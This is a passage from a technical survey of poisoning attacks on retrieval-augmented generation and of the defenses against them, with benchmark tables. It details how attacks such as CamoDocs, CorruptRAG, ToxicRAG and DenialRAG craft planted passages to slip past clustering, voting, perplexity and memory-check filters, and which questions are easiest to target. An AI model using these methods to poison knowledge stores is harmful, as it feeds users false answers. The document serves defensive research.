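The attack makes 30 token replacements in each honest half. For each replacement, it picks a random position and uses the gradient to find 1,000 tokens likely to increase L. It uses GPT-2 to narrow these to the 100 that leave the text most fluent, then chooses the one that increases L the most. It then joins each altered honest half to its false half, which it leaves unchanged so that the passage still persuades the model. Preparing the ten passages for one question takes about 32 minutes on one graphics processor.

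Jung and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the attack success rate against the full TrustRAG system on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| False drafts only | 8.7% |
| Honest drafts added | 10.4% |
| Drafts cut in half before pairing | 11.5% |
| Words replaced to increase dispersion | 28.7% |
| Fluency step added | 29.1% |

The dispersion loss accounts for 17.2 of the 20.4 percentage points gained. But replacing the same number of words at random gave an ASR of 16.3%, so some of that gain comes simply from changing the text.

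Similarities measured with TrustRAG's own encoder help explain the rest. The planted passages had an average cosine similarity to one another of 0.90 under random replacement, just above TrustRAG's threshold of 0.88, and 0.84 with the dispersion loss, just below it. The spread the attack created with the surrogate therefore carried over to TrustRAG's encoder, even though the attack never had access to it.

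Changing the clustering algorithm did not help. Jung and colleagues replaced K-means with DBSCAN, which forms a group only where points are dense and labels the rest as noise. DBSCAN labeled at least 95% of the passages as noise and found no group tight enough to remove. The attack success rate rose to between 37% and 39%.

### Where CamoDocs is weaker

The next table compares CamoDocs with black-box PoisonedRAG, both with ten planted passages per question. The last two columns average the ASR over seven defenses, including TrustRAG. Each figure is based on 1,000 questions, and a language model judged whether the attacks succeeded. On a sample of 100 questions, its verdicts matched those of human readers 93% of the time.

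| Questions and answering model | TrustRAG: PoisonedRAG | TrustRAG: CamoDocs | Seven defenses: PoisonedRAG | Seven defenses: CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.1% | 43.9% | 60.8% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 5.6% | 23.9% | 44.8% | 61.8% |
| HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 42.6% | 55.1% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1% | 9.1% | 41.9% | 31.6% |
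| MS-MARCO, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 24.7% |

The high averages for the two commercial models are weak evidence about clustering, since most of the seven defenses work in other ways. One removes passages that contain a close match to the question. It stops PoisonedRAG almost completely but has no effect on CamoDocs, which raises CamoDocs's average relative to PoisonedRAG's. With TrustRAG as the defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the attacker's answer only 8.3% of the time.

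On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, CamoDocs's success rate against TrustRAG is only about three percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's, and its average over the seven defenses is lower. This is probably because fewer planted passages outrank the genuine ones without the copied question. When Jung and colleagues put the question back in front of each CamoDocs passage, the average success rate over the seven defenses rose to 43.4% on Natural Questions and 46.9% on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, the same change lowered the success rate against TrustRAG from 29.1% to 10.4%, because the passages moved closer to the question and to one another. The need to be close to the question therefore does constrain the attacker, but on HotpotQA, planted passages still rank high when they are too far from the question to form a tight cluster.

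The attack is also somewhat weaker with embedding models other than Contriever. Against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, the ASR was 29.1% with Contriever, 25.0% with a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 20.9% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

### Whether a perplexity filter would catch it

CamoDocs passages read strangely, with unrelated brand and place names interrupting the sentences. Jung and colleagues write that the attack changes only a few tokens, but 30 replacements are a lot for half of a 100-word draft, even if some fall on the same position. The fluency step reduced the average perplexity under GPT-2 from 739 to 401, but 99% of clean MS-MARCO documents have a perplexity below 220.

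Jung and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, and the attack still succeeded 75.9% of the time. But they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any clean passage retrieved for HotpotQA, so that the filter would never remove a clean one. That threshold was a log perplexity of 9.93, or a perplexity of about 20,500, which is roughly 50 times the average for CamoDocs passages. A filter this lenient would have let through even the HotFlip token strings that ordinary perplexity filters catch easily.

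A threshold at the 99th percentile of clean text would probably catch many CamoDocs passages, though nobody has measured how many. The right threshold for HotpotQA could be well above 220, because its clean passages evidently include some very improbable text. Comparing the two halves of a passage, as RAGuard does, looks more promising. If the untouched false half had a perplexity of 30 and both halves were equally long, the altered half would need a perplexity of over 5,000 for the whole passage to reach 401.

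However, one of the seven defenses used a language model to judge whether each passage was legitimate evidence for the question, and CamoDocs still succeeded against it 71.2% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who expected a perplexity filter could also restrict the replacements further, but that would leave fewer words that increase the dispersion, so the passages might become similar enough for TrustRAG to remove them. A clustering filter and a perplexity filter could be stronger together than either is alone, but testing this would require an attack designed for both.

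### GuardRAG against attackers who know it

Jiao and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on GuardRAG. In the first, called 3+2 diversification, the attacker splits the five passages into a group of three and a group of two with different meanings. In the second, a white-box attack, the attacker generates 15 candidate passages and uses feedback from the defense to select five that are less concentrated but still rank high in retrieval.

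| Attack | ASR without GuardRAG | ASR with GuardRAG | Poison removed | Accuracy with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+2 diversification | 76% | 6% | 99% | 88% |
| White-box | 77% | 23% | 72% | 64% |

The diversification result mostly reflects a weak attack, so it isn't strong evidence for the defense. GuardRAG removes only one group per question. If the attacker had succeeded in separating the five passages into groups of three and two, GuardRAG could have removed at most three of them, or 60%. It removed 99%, so in nearly every case all five passages must have ended up in the same group.

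The white-box attack is more informative, since it roughly quadrupled the success rate that diversification achieved. Its search is still limited, because the attacker only chooses five of 15 finished passages, which allows 3,003 combinations. CamoDocs also rewrites passages to increase their distance from one another. The 23% is therefore a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve. Jung and colleagues did not test CamoDocs against GuardRAG or RAGDefender, so its effectiveness against them is unknown.

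### A single planted passage

A single planted passage does not form a cluster, because similarity is measured between passages. GuardRAG considers only groups of three or more, so it can remove one or two planted passages only if they happen to be grouped with clean ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be too weak when the retriever returns few poisoned passages.

Planting more passages can even make an attack less successful. Jung and colleagues tested CorruptRAG, which needs only one passage per question, against TrustRAG on HotpotQA. The attack succeeded 30.0% of the time with one passage but only 8.3% with ten, because the ten were so alike. CamoDocs's success rate also fell, from 29.1% to 19.0%, when the number of planted passages increased from 10 to 25.

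A single CorruptRAG passage was more effective against TrustRAG than ten CamoDocs passages on all three open models and all three question sets in the study. CorruptRAG needs no gradients or surrogate encoder, so an attacker can get around clustering without an elaborate attack. However, it copies the question into the passage, so a filter that looks for the question stops it.

The filter can also remove genuine evidence and keep a single planted passage. If four genuine reports of an event agree and one planted passage contradicts them, the genuine reports form the tight cluster. Jiao and colleagues tested part of this situation by adding paraphrases of correct passages to a clean retrieved set. GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the clean passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the original clean set. They didn't add a planted passage to these sets, but if they had, fewer genuine passages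 would have remained to contradict it.

### What the released code does

Kumar and Sahaym tested TrustRAG's clustering stage and RAGDefender on the original PoisonedRAG passages for 100 target questions from Natural Questions, using the released code and default settings. For each question, they combined five planted passages with five clean ones and gave the filters the five that ranked highest. They did this once with the copied question in front of each planted passage and once without it.

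| Filter | Question copied | Planted passages among the five | Planted passages removed | Planted passages left per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Yes | 4.79 | 99.0% | 0.05 |
| TrustRAG | No | 2.40 | 85.0% | 0.36 |
| RAGDefender | Yes | 4.79 | 71.4% | 1.37 |
| RAGDefender | No | 2.40 | 59.6% | 0.97 |

With the copied question, all five retrieved passages were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned an empty context for 84. Results on those questions don't show whether TrustRAG can distinguish planted passages from clean ones, because a filter that removed every passage would score just as well. An empty context also leaves the user with either a refusal or an answer based only on the model's training.

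Kumar and Sahaym also gave the filters all ten passages, which is a better test because half of them are clean. With the copied question, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the clean ones, while RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 5.2%. Without the copied question, the rates for planted passages fell slightly, to 98.0% for TrustRAG and 83.0% for RAGDefender. Both filters can therefore distinguish planted passages from clean ones when there are five similar planted passages. Like the copied question, that similarity is a cue created by how the passages were constructed, and padding them weakens it.

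### What clustering costs when nobody is attacking

Genuine passages also cluster, particularly when several report the same event. Jung and colleagues measured the consequences on NeoQA, a set of questions about 1,440 news articles. The articles describe invented events, so a model can't answer from what it learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 29.13% of the questions correctly with retrieval and 3.28% without it.

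With no attack, turning on TrustRAG reduced accuracy to 5.79% because its filter removed 91.48% of the retrieved passages. The filter uses K-means to split each question's five passages into two groups, and removing one group can eliminate at most four passages, or 80%. To average 91.48%, TrustRAG must have removed all five passages for at least 57% of the questions.

The same filter looked much less harmful on HotpotQA, where it removed 12.78% of the passages and accuracy fell from 49.10% to 43.70%. One reason is that the passages retrieved for HotpotQA resemble one another less. Another is that the model could answer 37.20% of the questions without any documents, which hides part of the harm. Tests of how much a filter harms accuracy should therefore use questions that the model can't answer from memory.

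Adjusting TrustRAG's similarity threshold did not solve the problem on NeoQA.

| Threshold | Passages removed, no attack | Accuracy, no attack | ASR of CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 97.93% | 4.93% | 8.99% |
| 0.88 (default) | 91.48% | 5.79% | 23.25% |
| 0.90 | 86.81% | 7.69% | 25.24% |
| 0.99 | 63.87% | 12.62% | 24.98% |

A lower threshold stops more attacks but leaves the model with almost no passages. At a threshold of 0.99, TrustRAG still removed nearly two thirds of the passages. Few genuine articles should be that similar, so another part of the filter was probably removing passages too. At the default threshold, the system answered more questions correctly with the attack (9.08%) than without it. The CamoDocs passages made the retrieved sets more varied, so TrustRAG removed only 55.19% of the passages.

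The filter would probably remove fewer harmless passages from an ordinary news collection than from NeoQA, because a language model wrote NeoQA's articles, and they may be more alike than articles by different reporters. Real collections can also be repetitive, such as when many outlets reprint one news agency's report or a company stores successive versions of a policy. An operator can measure this effect without any poisoned passages by running the filter on ordinary questions and counting how many passages it removes and how often it leaves none.

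## Comparing passages and voting on the answer

Clustering filters treat close agreement between passages as a sign of poisoning, but voting defenses treat it as evidence that an answer is right, so the two fail in opposite situations. A single planted passage gets past a clustering filter but is usually outvoted, while a large group of them can win the vote.

### How RobustRAG collects and counts answers

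In an ordinary RAG prompt, one poisoned passage can change how the model reads all the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by showing the model one passage at a time. The version that counts keywords has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
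2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer adds nothing.
3. The program keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
4. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

RobustRAG counts keywords because whole answers rarely match word for word. "Sam Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" should count as the same vote. The threshold is

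μ = min(α · n, β),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the default for short answers is α = 0.2 and β = 3. With ten answers, a keyword needs a count of two. One poisoned passage can't get "Tim Cook" into the final prompt, but two can, and the model then has to choose between Cook and Altman. With five answers or fewer, a single poisoned passage is enough. Higher thresholds keep out more poison but also discard more honest keywords.

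Keywords lose too much information for long answers, so a second version votes on every token as the model writes. It computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately and adds them up. A passage can contribute at most 1 to any token's total, so two poisoned passages can reduce one token's lead over another by at most 2. If the honest passages give "Sam" 6.1 and the closest alternative 0.8, the lead is 5.3 and "Sam" wins whatever the two poisoned passages contain. When the lead is small, this version can fall back on the token the model would choose without any passages.

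### A vote over ten passages

In the simplest vote, the most common answer wins. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the poisoned ones all name Tim Cook. In the first row of the table, one unpoisoned passage is an old article naming Mira Murati, who was briefly interim CEO in 2023. In the last row, most of the unpoisoned passages are about OpenAI but don't name its CEO.

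| | Altman | Murati | No answer | Cook (poisoned) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Altman |
| Six poisoned | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Cook |
| Two poisoned, few useful passages | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Tie |

A certificate has to hold for every possible attack, including one in which the poisoned passages support Murati. Let k′ be the number of poisoned passages. The honest winner is safe if

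(honest votes for the winner) − (honest votes for the runner-up) > k′.

In the first row, the margin is 6 − 1 = 5, which is more than 2, so two poisoned passages can't change the result. With six poisoned passages, the margin of 4 is less than 6, and even a unanimous honest vote loses. In the last row, only a fifth of the passages are poisoned, but the margin is only 2, the same as the number of poisoned passages, so the result isn't guaranteed. The number of honest passages that answer the question therefore matters more than the number retrieved.

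### What the certificate proves

The certificate for keywords sorts them into three groups by how many clean passages they come from. Suppose a keyword needs a count of two to survive and one passage is poisoned. Keywords from two or more clean passages always survive, and keywords from none never do. The attacker can affect only keywords from exactly one clean passage, which survive if the poisoned passage repeats them. A tester runs the final step on every combination of these keywords and checks that the answer is correct each time. If there are more than 15 such keywords, the tester counts the question as uncertified.

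The proof allows the attacker to know everything about the system, write anything in the poisoned passages and place them at any rank, so it also covers adaptive attacks that haven't been invented yet. It assumes that at most k′ retrieved passages are poisoned, that the remaining clean passages are unchanged, and that the model always gives the same output for the same input. The calculation uses the clean passages and the correct answer, so it can measure the share of test questions that are safe but can't certify a new question from a user.

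Xiang and colleagues got these results using keyword voting with Mistral 7B on 100 questions from each set, with one of the ten passages poisoned. RealTimeQA's questions are about recent news.

| | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under a poisoning attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTimeQA | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 64% | 26% |

The best possible attack would leave accuracy on RealTimeQA between 38% and 72%. On a multiple-choice version, where a plain vote works, the certified accuracy was 71%. Certified accuracy falls as the number of poisoned passages grows, and it reaches zero when five of the ten passages are poisoned.

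### Contradiction graphs

RobustRAG's final prompt contains only keywords, so it leaves out most of the evidence. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose passages, then gives the model the chosen passages in full. It compares every pair of answers with a natural-language-inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one statement supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. It then builds a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two passages whose answers contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

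Suppose passages 4 and 5 are poisoned, and the NLI model fails to detect that passage 5 contradicts passages 1 and 2. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} might then tie as the largest with no detected contradictions, and ReliabilityRAG would choose the first because passage 3 ranks higher than passage 5. Checking every subset takes milliseconds for up to 20 passages. For larger retrieved sets, ReliabilityRAG samples small groups of passages, favoring higher-ranked ones, and builds the graph from the groups' answers.

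With a perfect NLI model and fewer than half the passages poisoned, the method keeps exactly the honest passages. All honest passages agree, so they form one allowed set. An allowed set with a poisoned passage can't contain an honest one, so it is smaller than the honest set.

A second theorem allows for NLI errors. If at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and the NLI error rates are low enough, the probability of keeping any poisoned passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. For 15 passages with three poisoned, one choice of the theorem's constants requires the NLI model to wrongly flag a contradiction in fewer than about 2% of honest pairs and to miss fewer than about 25% of real contradictions. The model that Shen and colleagues used classifies about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures suggest that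 the 2% limit is demanding, though they don't measure the same error rates.

The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. An attacker can probably violate this assumption, because honest answers resemble one another. If a false answer is worded so that the NLI model misses its conflict with one honest answer, the model will tend to miss its conflicts with the others too.

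The method preserves long answers much better than keyword voting. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages. The attack is a prompt injection in the top-ranked passage. A language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
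| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

Kumar and Sahaym got a very different result when they planted five poisoned passages per question and gave their own version of this filter ten candidates. On Natural Questions, the filter missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages and removed 45.8% of the clean ones. At those rates, if all five planted passages are among the ten, filtering raises the poisoned share of the passages reaching the model from 50% to about 63%. On the medical collection, the filter missed every poisoned passage and removed 18.5% of the clean ones.

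This doesn't contradict either theorem, since five out of ten is outside both limits. The planted passages all agree, while the clean ones can include irrelevant or conflicting text, so the largest consistent set is often the poisoned one. The preference for high ranks may make this worse, because copying the question into the planted passages moves them to the top. Kumar and Sahaym also used a small NLI model, so the original might do better.

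### Graph cuts

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, replace the yes-or-no contradictions with degrees of support and conflict. RADAR gives each passage i a label y_i, which is 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it, and looks for the labels that minimize

E(y) = Σ [ y_i · F_i + (1 − y_i) · S_i ] + Σ M_ij · |y_i − y_j|.

S_i is the penalty for removing passage i, which is high if the passage ranks high and its answer agrees with many others. F_i is the penalty for keeping it, which is high if its answer contradicts the most widely supported ones. M_ij measures how much the answers from passages i and j support each other, so the last term penalizes keeping one passage and removing the other.

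This is equivalent to a minimum-cut problem. The passages form a network between a "keep" end and a "remove" end, and an algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that separates the two ends when cut. The solution is exact, meaning that no other labels have a lower E, but this doesn't guarantee protection against poisoning. If two poisoned passages agree and the only clean passage contradicts both, the clean one has no support from the others. Its S is then close to zero and its F is high, so the exact solution removes it.

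For questions whose answers change over time, RADAR adds its previous answer to the network as another node. Chen and colleagues tested this on 500 such questions, retrieving 50 web pages each time. With poison in the top-ranked position, the ASR was 53% without a defense, 34% with RobustRAG, 28% with ReliabilityRAG and 18% with RADAR. Reusing previous answers could also help an attacker, since a false answer that RADAR accepts once becomes evidence in the next round.

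Chen and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that Shen and colleagues had proposed. The planted text leads the model to answer "A or B", where A is correct, so that the NLI model finds no contradiction with A. With the planted text ranked first of 50, the ASR rose from 5% to 8%. With it ranked first of ten, the ASR fell from 11% to 10%. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the attack uses one fixed strategy designed against another defense and doesn't search for wording that raises S or lowers F.

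### Geometric consensus

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a majority without generating separate answers. A second model, the surrogate encoder, reads the question alone and then with each passage. RAGSentinel represents the change each passage makes to the encoder's internal state as a vector. It drops the dimensions that barely respond, shortens unusually long vectors, and subtracts the average vector to remove what the passages have in common.

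RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A few outliers barely move this point. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, so for the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 it is 3, while the average is 22. RAGSentinel scores each passage by how much its direction differs from those of the median and its nearest neighbors, and gives the model at most half of the passages, rounded up.

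Quan and colleagues prove that the selected passages are all honest if fewer than half the passages are poisoned, the honest vectors are close together, and the poisoned vectors are far from the honest ones. The last condition depends on the encoder, which isn't guaranteed to place a false statement's vector far from the honest ones.

The second assumption is also stronger than it sounds. Suppose one of ten passages is poisoned, and its vector is at distance D from the center of the honest vectors. Subtracting the average makes the ten vectors sum to zero, so the honest center is only D/10 from the origin. The theorem requires 1.25 times the largest distance between two honest vectors to be less than D/10, so any two honest vectors must be less than 0.08 · D apart. Real passages on the same topic probably vary more than that, so the case for RAGSentinel depends mainly on its experiments.

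Those results are good when few passages are poisoned. With one PoisonedRAG passage among ten and Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR on Natural Questions was 3%, compared with 38% without a defense and 6% with RobustRAG. But accuracy without an attack fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA. In tests with Mistral 7B, the ASR stayed below 14% with up to two poisoned passages, but with four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

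Three adaptive attacks each pick a passage from several candidates to get past a particular step of the defense. They raised the ASR only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. The attackers knew the algorithm but couldn't query the surrogate encoder. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, so an attacker could guess it or select passages that work on several common encoders. Quan and colleagues leave defending against an attacker with access to the encoder as an open problem.

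### How attackers get around the guarantees

The guarantees in these proofs no longer hold if an attacker plants enough passages to violate their assumptions. Jung and colleagues tested RobustRAG by planting ten passages per question. Their attack, CamoDocs, which deliberately varies the passages, succeeded 53.0% to 64.4% of the time on HotpotQA across five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They point out that RobustRAG needs poisoned passages to make up less than half of the retrieved set, a condition that both CamoDocs and PoisonedRAG violate.

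The table gives the ASR against RobustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Planted per question | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 52.9% | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 53.1% | 25.3% | 20.4% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 50.5% | 29.5% | 20.4% |

PoisonedRAG does at least about as well as CamoDocs on every question set, so the variation between CamoDocs passages doesn't explain why the vote fails. CorruptRAG's success is more surprising because it uses a single passage, which can't form a majority of the retrieved set. The likely explanation is that very few honest passages answer the question by themselves, as in the last row of the voting example. RobustRAG's own tests, which used ten Google results per question, found an ASR of at most 15% with one poisoned passage. More of those results probably answered the question. CorruptRAG's wording, which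 can present the correct answer as outdated, may also have contributed to its success.

Voting therefore depends on having several unpoisoned passages that each contain the answer. An attacker can look for questions that few such passages answer, such as those about a small company, a minor product or an event from this morning.

### Can any method survive a poisoned majority?

Xiang and colleagues argue that when poisoned passages outnumber the useful honest ones, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. Two opposite situations can produce the same retrieved set. Suppose six passages say that a company's CEO is Lee and four say that it is Novak. Either Novak is the CEO and an attacker planted the six, or Lee is the CEO and an attacker planted the four. If the attacker can imitate honest writing, the ten passages can be identical in both cases. Any method that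 uses only those passages, however good its model or elaborate its graph, must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong in one of them.

Something outside the text has to break the tie, such as the model's parametric knowledge, the identity of the sources or their search rank. Designers disagree about whether these signals are trustworthy. Xiang and colleagues exclude ranks and dates because an attacker can manipulate them, but Shen and colleagues rely on rank because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate it.

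Both teams argue that the majority problem should rarely arise in web search, because an attacker might get one or two pages into the top ten but is unlikely to control most of them. Many tests build in this assumption. RobustRAG's main tests and RAGSentinel's default setting both poison one passage in ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples subsets of the passages and combines their embeddings before the model answers. Its tests poison one of eight passages by default (20%, rounded down).

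The reply is convincing for a popular question on a well-defended search engine, where many independent sites give the answer and an attacker would have to outrank most of them. It is much weaker for a private document store with vector search, where a passage can often rank highly just by copying the question. A large collection adds little protection. Jung and colleagues' planted passages for 100 questions made up only 0.019% of the HotpotQA database, but of its millions of documents, they had to outrank only the few about each question.

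Even on the web, votes from different pages may not be independent, because several honest sites can repeat one planted claim and each adds a vote for it. An operator can estimate how much protection voting offers by retrieving clean passages for ordinary questions and counting how many passages per question give the correct answer on their own. If that number is usually two, two planted passages can force a tie.

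### Questions that need several passages

Isolating passages also makes some questions impossible to answer. For example, one HotpotQA question is about what an association voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. One passage might say that his father is Peter Schmeichel, and another that Peter was voted the world's best goalkeeper. Neither is enough alone, so the model should reply "I don't know" to both. The only vote then comes from a poisoned passage that states the whole false answer.

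Quan and colleagues measured accuracy with no attack for plain RAG and RobustRAG.

| Model | Natural Questions: plain | Natural Questions: RobustRAG | HotpotQA: plain | HotpotQA: RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 64% | 73% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 67% | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 55% |

RobustRAG lowers accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points on Natural Questions and by 16 to 21 on HotpotQA. It also protects less on HotpotQA, where attacks with one PoisonedRAG passage had an ASR of 23% to 34%, compared with 6% to 18% on Natural Questions, though HotpotQA was also easier to attack without a defense.

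ReliabilityRAG and RADAR can also lose evidence that is split between two passages. Both give the model several passages together at the end, but they first discard passages that don't produce a useful answer alone. Neither paper's main tests use a question set designed to require several passages.

RobustRAG can instead put neighboring passages into groups and collect one answer from each group. On RealTimeQA, groups of three eliminated a loss of 7 percentage points in ordinary accuracy, but certified accuracy fell. Ten passages make only four groups, so two poisoned passages in different groups can force a tie. Grouping also helps only if passages that belong together are in the same group.

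Xiang and colleagues suggest, as future work, splitting a complex question into simpler ones and voting on each. For the Schmeichel question, the system would first ask who Kasper's father is and then what the association voted him to be. Each vote would need a majority of benign passages, and an attacker who won the first vote could send the second search to the wrong person.

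## Checking retrieved text against what the model already knows

When poisoned passages win the vote, the model's parametric knowledge is the easiest outside evidence to check them against. A model that has learned who runs OpenAI can reject the answer "Tim Cook" even if all five passages give it. Attackers have responded by writing passages in which they acknowledge the conflict and explain it away, usually by claiming that the fact has changed or that earlier sources were mistaken.

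### What the model is asked

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) aimed to handle bad search results, whether planted or not. They collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions and found that roughly 70% of the retrieved passages didn't directly contain the answer. For 19.2% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right either with the search results or without them, but not both. In these conflicts, the answer from memory was right 47.4% of the time and the answer based on the search results 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would give the wrong answer in about half of them.

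Astute RAG resolves such conflicts in three steps:

1. The model writes down what it remembers about the question, or declines if it has nothing reliable. With a limit of one passage per question, it wrote 0.69 on average, so it declined about 31% of the time.
2. The system labels each passage as memory or search result. The model sorts the passages into groups that agree with one another and sets aside the irrelevant ones.
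3. The model proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable. It considers where the passages came from, how many agree and how thorough they are. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), it also considers its own confidence.

In one example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's memory gave the wrong answer, Zachary Levi, and one search result seemed to support it. Four others named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi and answered correctly, so agreement between search results outweighed its memory. Overall, Astute RAG chose the right side in about 80% of conflicts.

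TrustRAG's second stage, which follows its clustering filter, is similar. Zhou and colleagues first ask the model to write a text of under 50 words from memory, or to say "I don't know". They then ask it to combine this text with the remaining passages, leaving out any that dictate an answer without supporting context, are irrelevant, or conflict with the most consistent information. Finally, the model receives its own text and the combined information, with a warning that the outside information may be unreliable, and gives the best answer it can. SeCon-RAG also filters first, then checks for contradictions before the model answers.

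InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved passages lead to its answer. It has no separate step for drawing out what the model already knows, so that knowledge matters only if the model uses it in the explanation. The results depend heavily on the version. In Zhou and colleagues' test on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, InstructRAG raised the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 48% to 63%. Zhurekbay and colleagues used a version that instructs the model to be skeptical of retrieved text, and with GPT-4o-mini the rate fell from 65% to 36%.

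### How much the memory check adds

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG with and without its second stage. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of one PoisonedRAG passage with GPT-4o as the answering model. The last column shows how many questions GPT-4o answered correctly without any documents.

| Questions | ASR, no defense | ASR, clustering only | ASR, both stages | Correct without documents |
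|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 48% | 46% | 6% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 39% | 35% | 4% | 76% |
| MS-MARCO | 24% | 24% | 8% | 80% |

Nearly all the protection against a single malicious passage comes from the second stage. This stage also adds little overhead, since TrustRAG and Astute RAG each make three calls to the model and take about twice as long as plain RAG.

But the last column shows that these questions suit the defense. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time both without documents and with clean ones, so a system that threw away every document would have done just as well. The results are therefore good evidence that the check protects facts the model already knows, but little evidence about other questions.

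### Turning the conflict into a correction

A PoisonedRAG passage simply states the false answer. Four later attacks make a more elaborate claim, and each needs only one passage per question.

| Attack | What the passage claims about the correct answer | What it offers in support of the false one |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | It is out of date | Newer data |
| AuthChain | Usually nothing | A chain of invented evidence from experts or institutions |
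| ToxicRAG | People once accepted it, but later events overturned it | Agreement among several invented authorities |
| DenialRAG | It is a common mistake, and there is a reason earlier sources made it | An official-sounding record |

One variant of **CorruptRAG** fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the result as ordinary prose. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports success rates of 84% to 98% for both variants on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. It also tests four defenses, none of which asks the model to recall the answer first. One defense uses a language model to detect malicious text. On Natural Questions, it caught 95% of the passages that contained an explicit instruction to the model and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Against CorruptRAG, it flagged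 10% of the poisoned passages and 20% of the clean ones, which is worse than chance. Another defense adds more correct text to the context. This reduced the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 69% to 14%, but that of CorruptRAG's template variant only from 97% to 80%, since adding correct passages doesn't refute the template's claim that all such passages are out of date.

**ToxicRAG** (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for the supposed change. One example uses the question of who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, but the attacker wants the model to answer Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. In the passage, the attacker concedes that older cast lists name Wise, then invents a discovery in the studio's archives that corrects them. The attacker gives each draft alone to a language model and asks it the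 question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker revises the draft, by default up to twice.

Against four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, ToxicRAG succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. It matched or beat CorruptRAG and AuthChain in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, leading the best earlier attack by up to 11 percentage points. These rates probably overstate the danger in a large collection. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 clean passages along with 100 poisoned ones, so almost half of the retrieved passages were poisoned, including some written for other questions. They also drew the questions separately for each attack, so small differences between attacks may be due to chance. They tested no defenses, so it is unknown how well ToxicRAG works against a memory check.

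The **DenialRAG** attack uses a passage that names the correct answer and rejects it. In one example, season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes and the attacker wants the model to answer 24. The passage attributes 23 to old summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode. Attackers had tended to avoid mentioning the correct answer because it might prompt the model to answer from its training. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that mentioning it helped the attack on the four models they used to test parts of the method. Removing the denial lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points on average, and keeping a correction without naming the correct answer lowered it by about 9.

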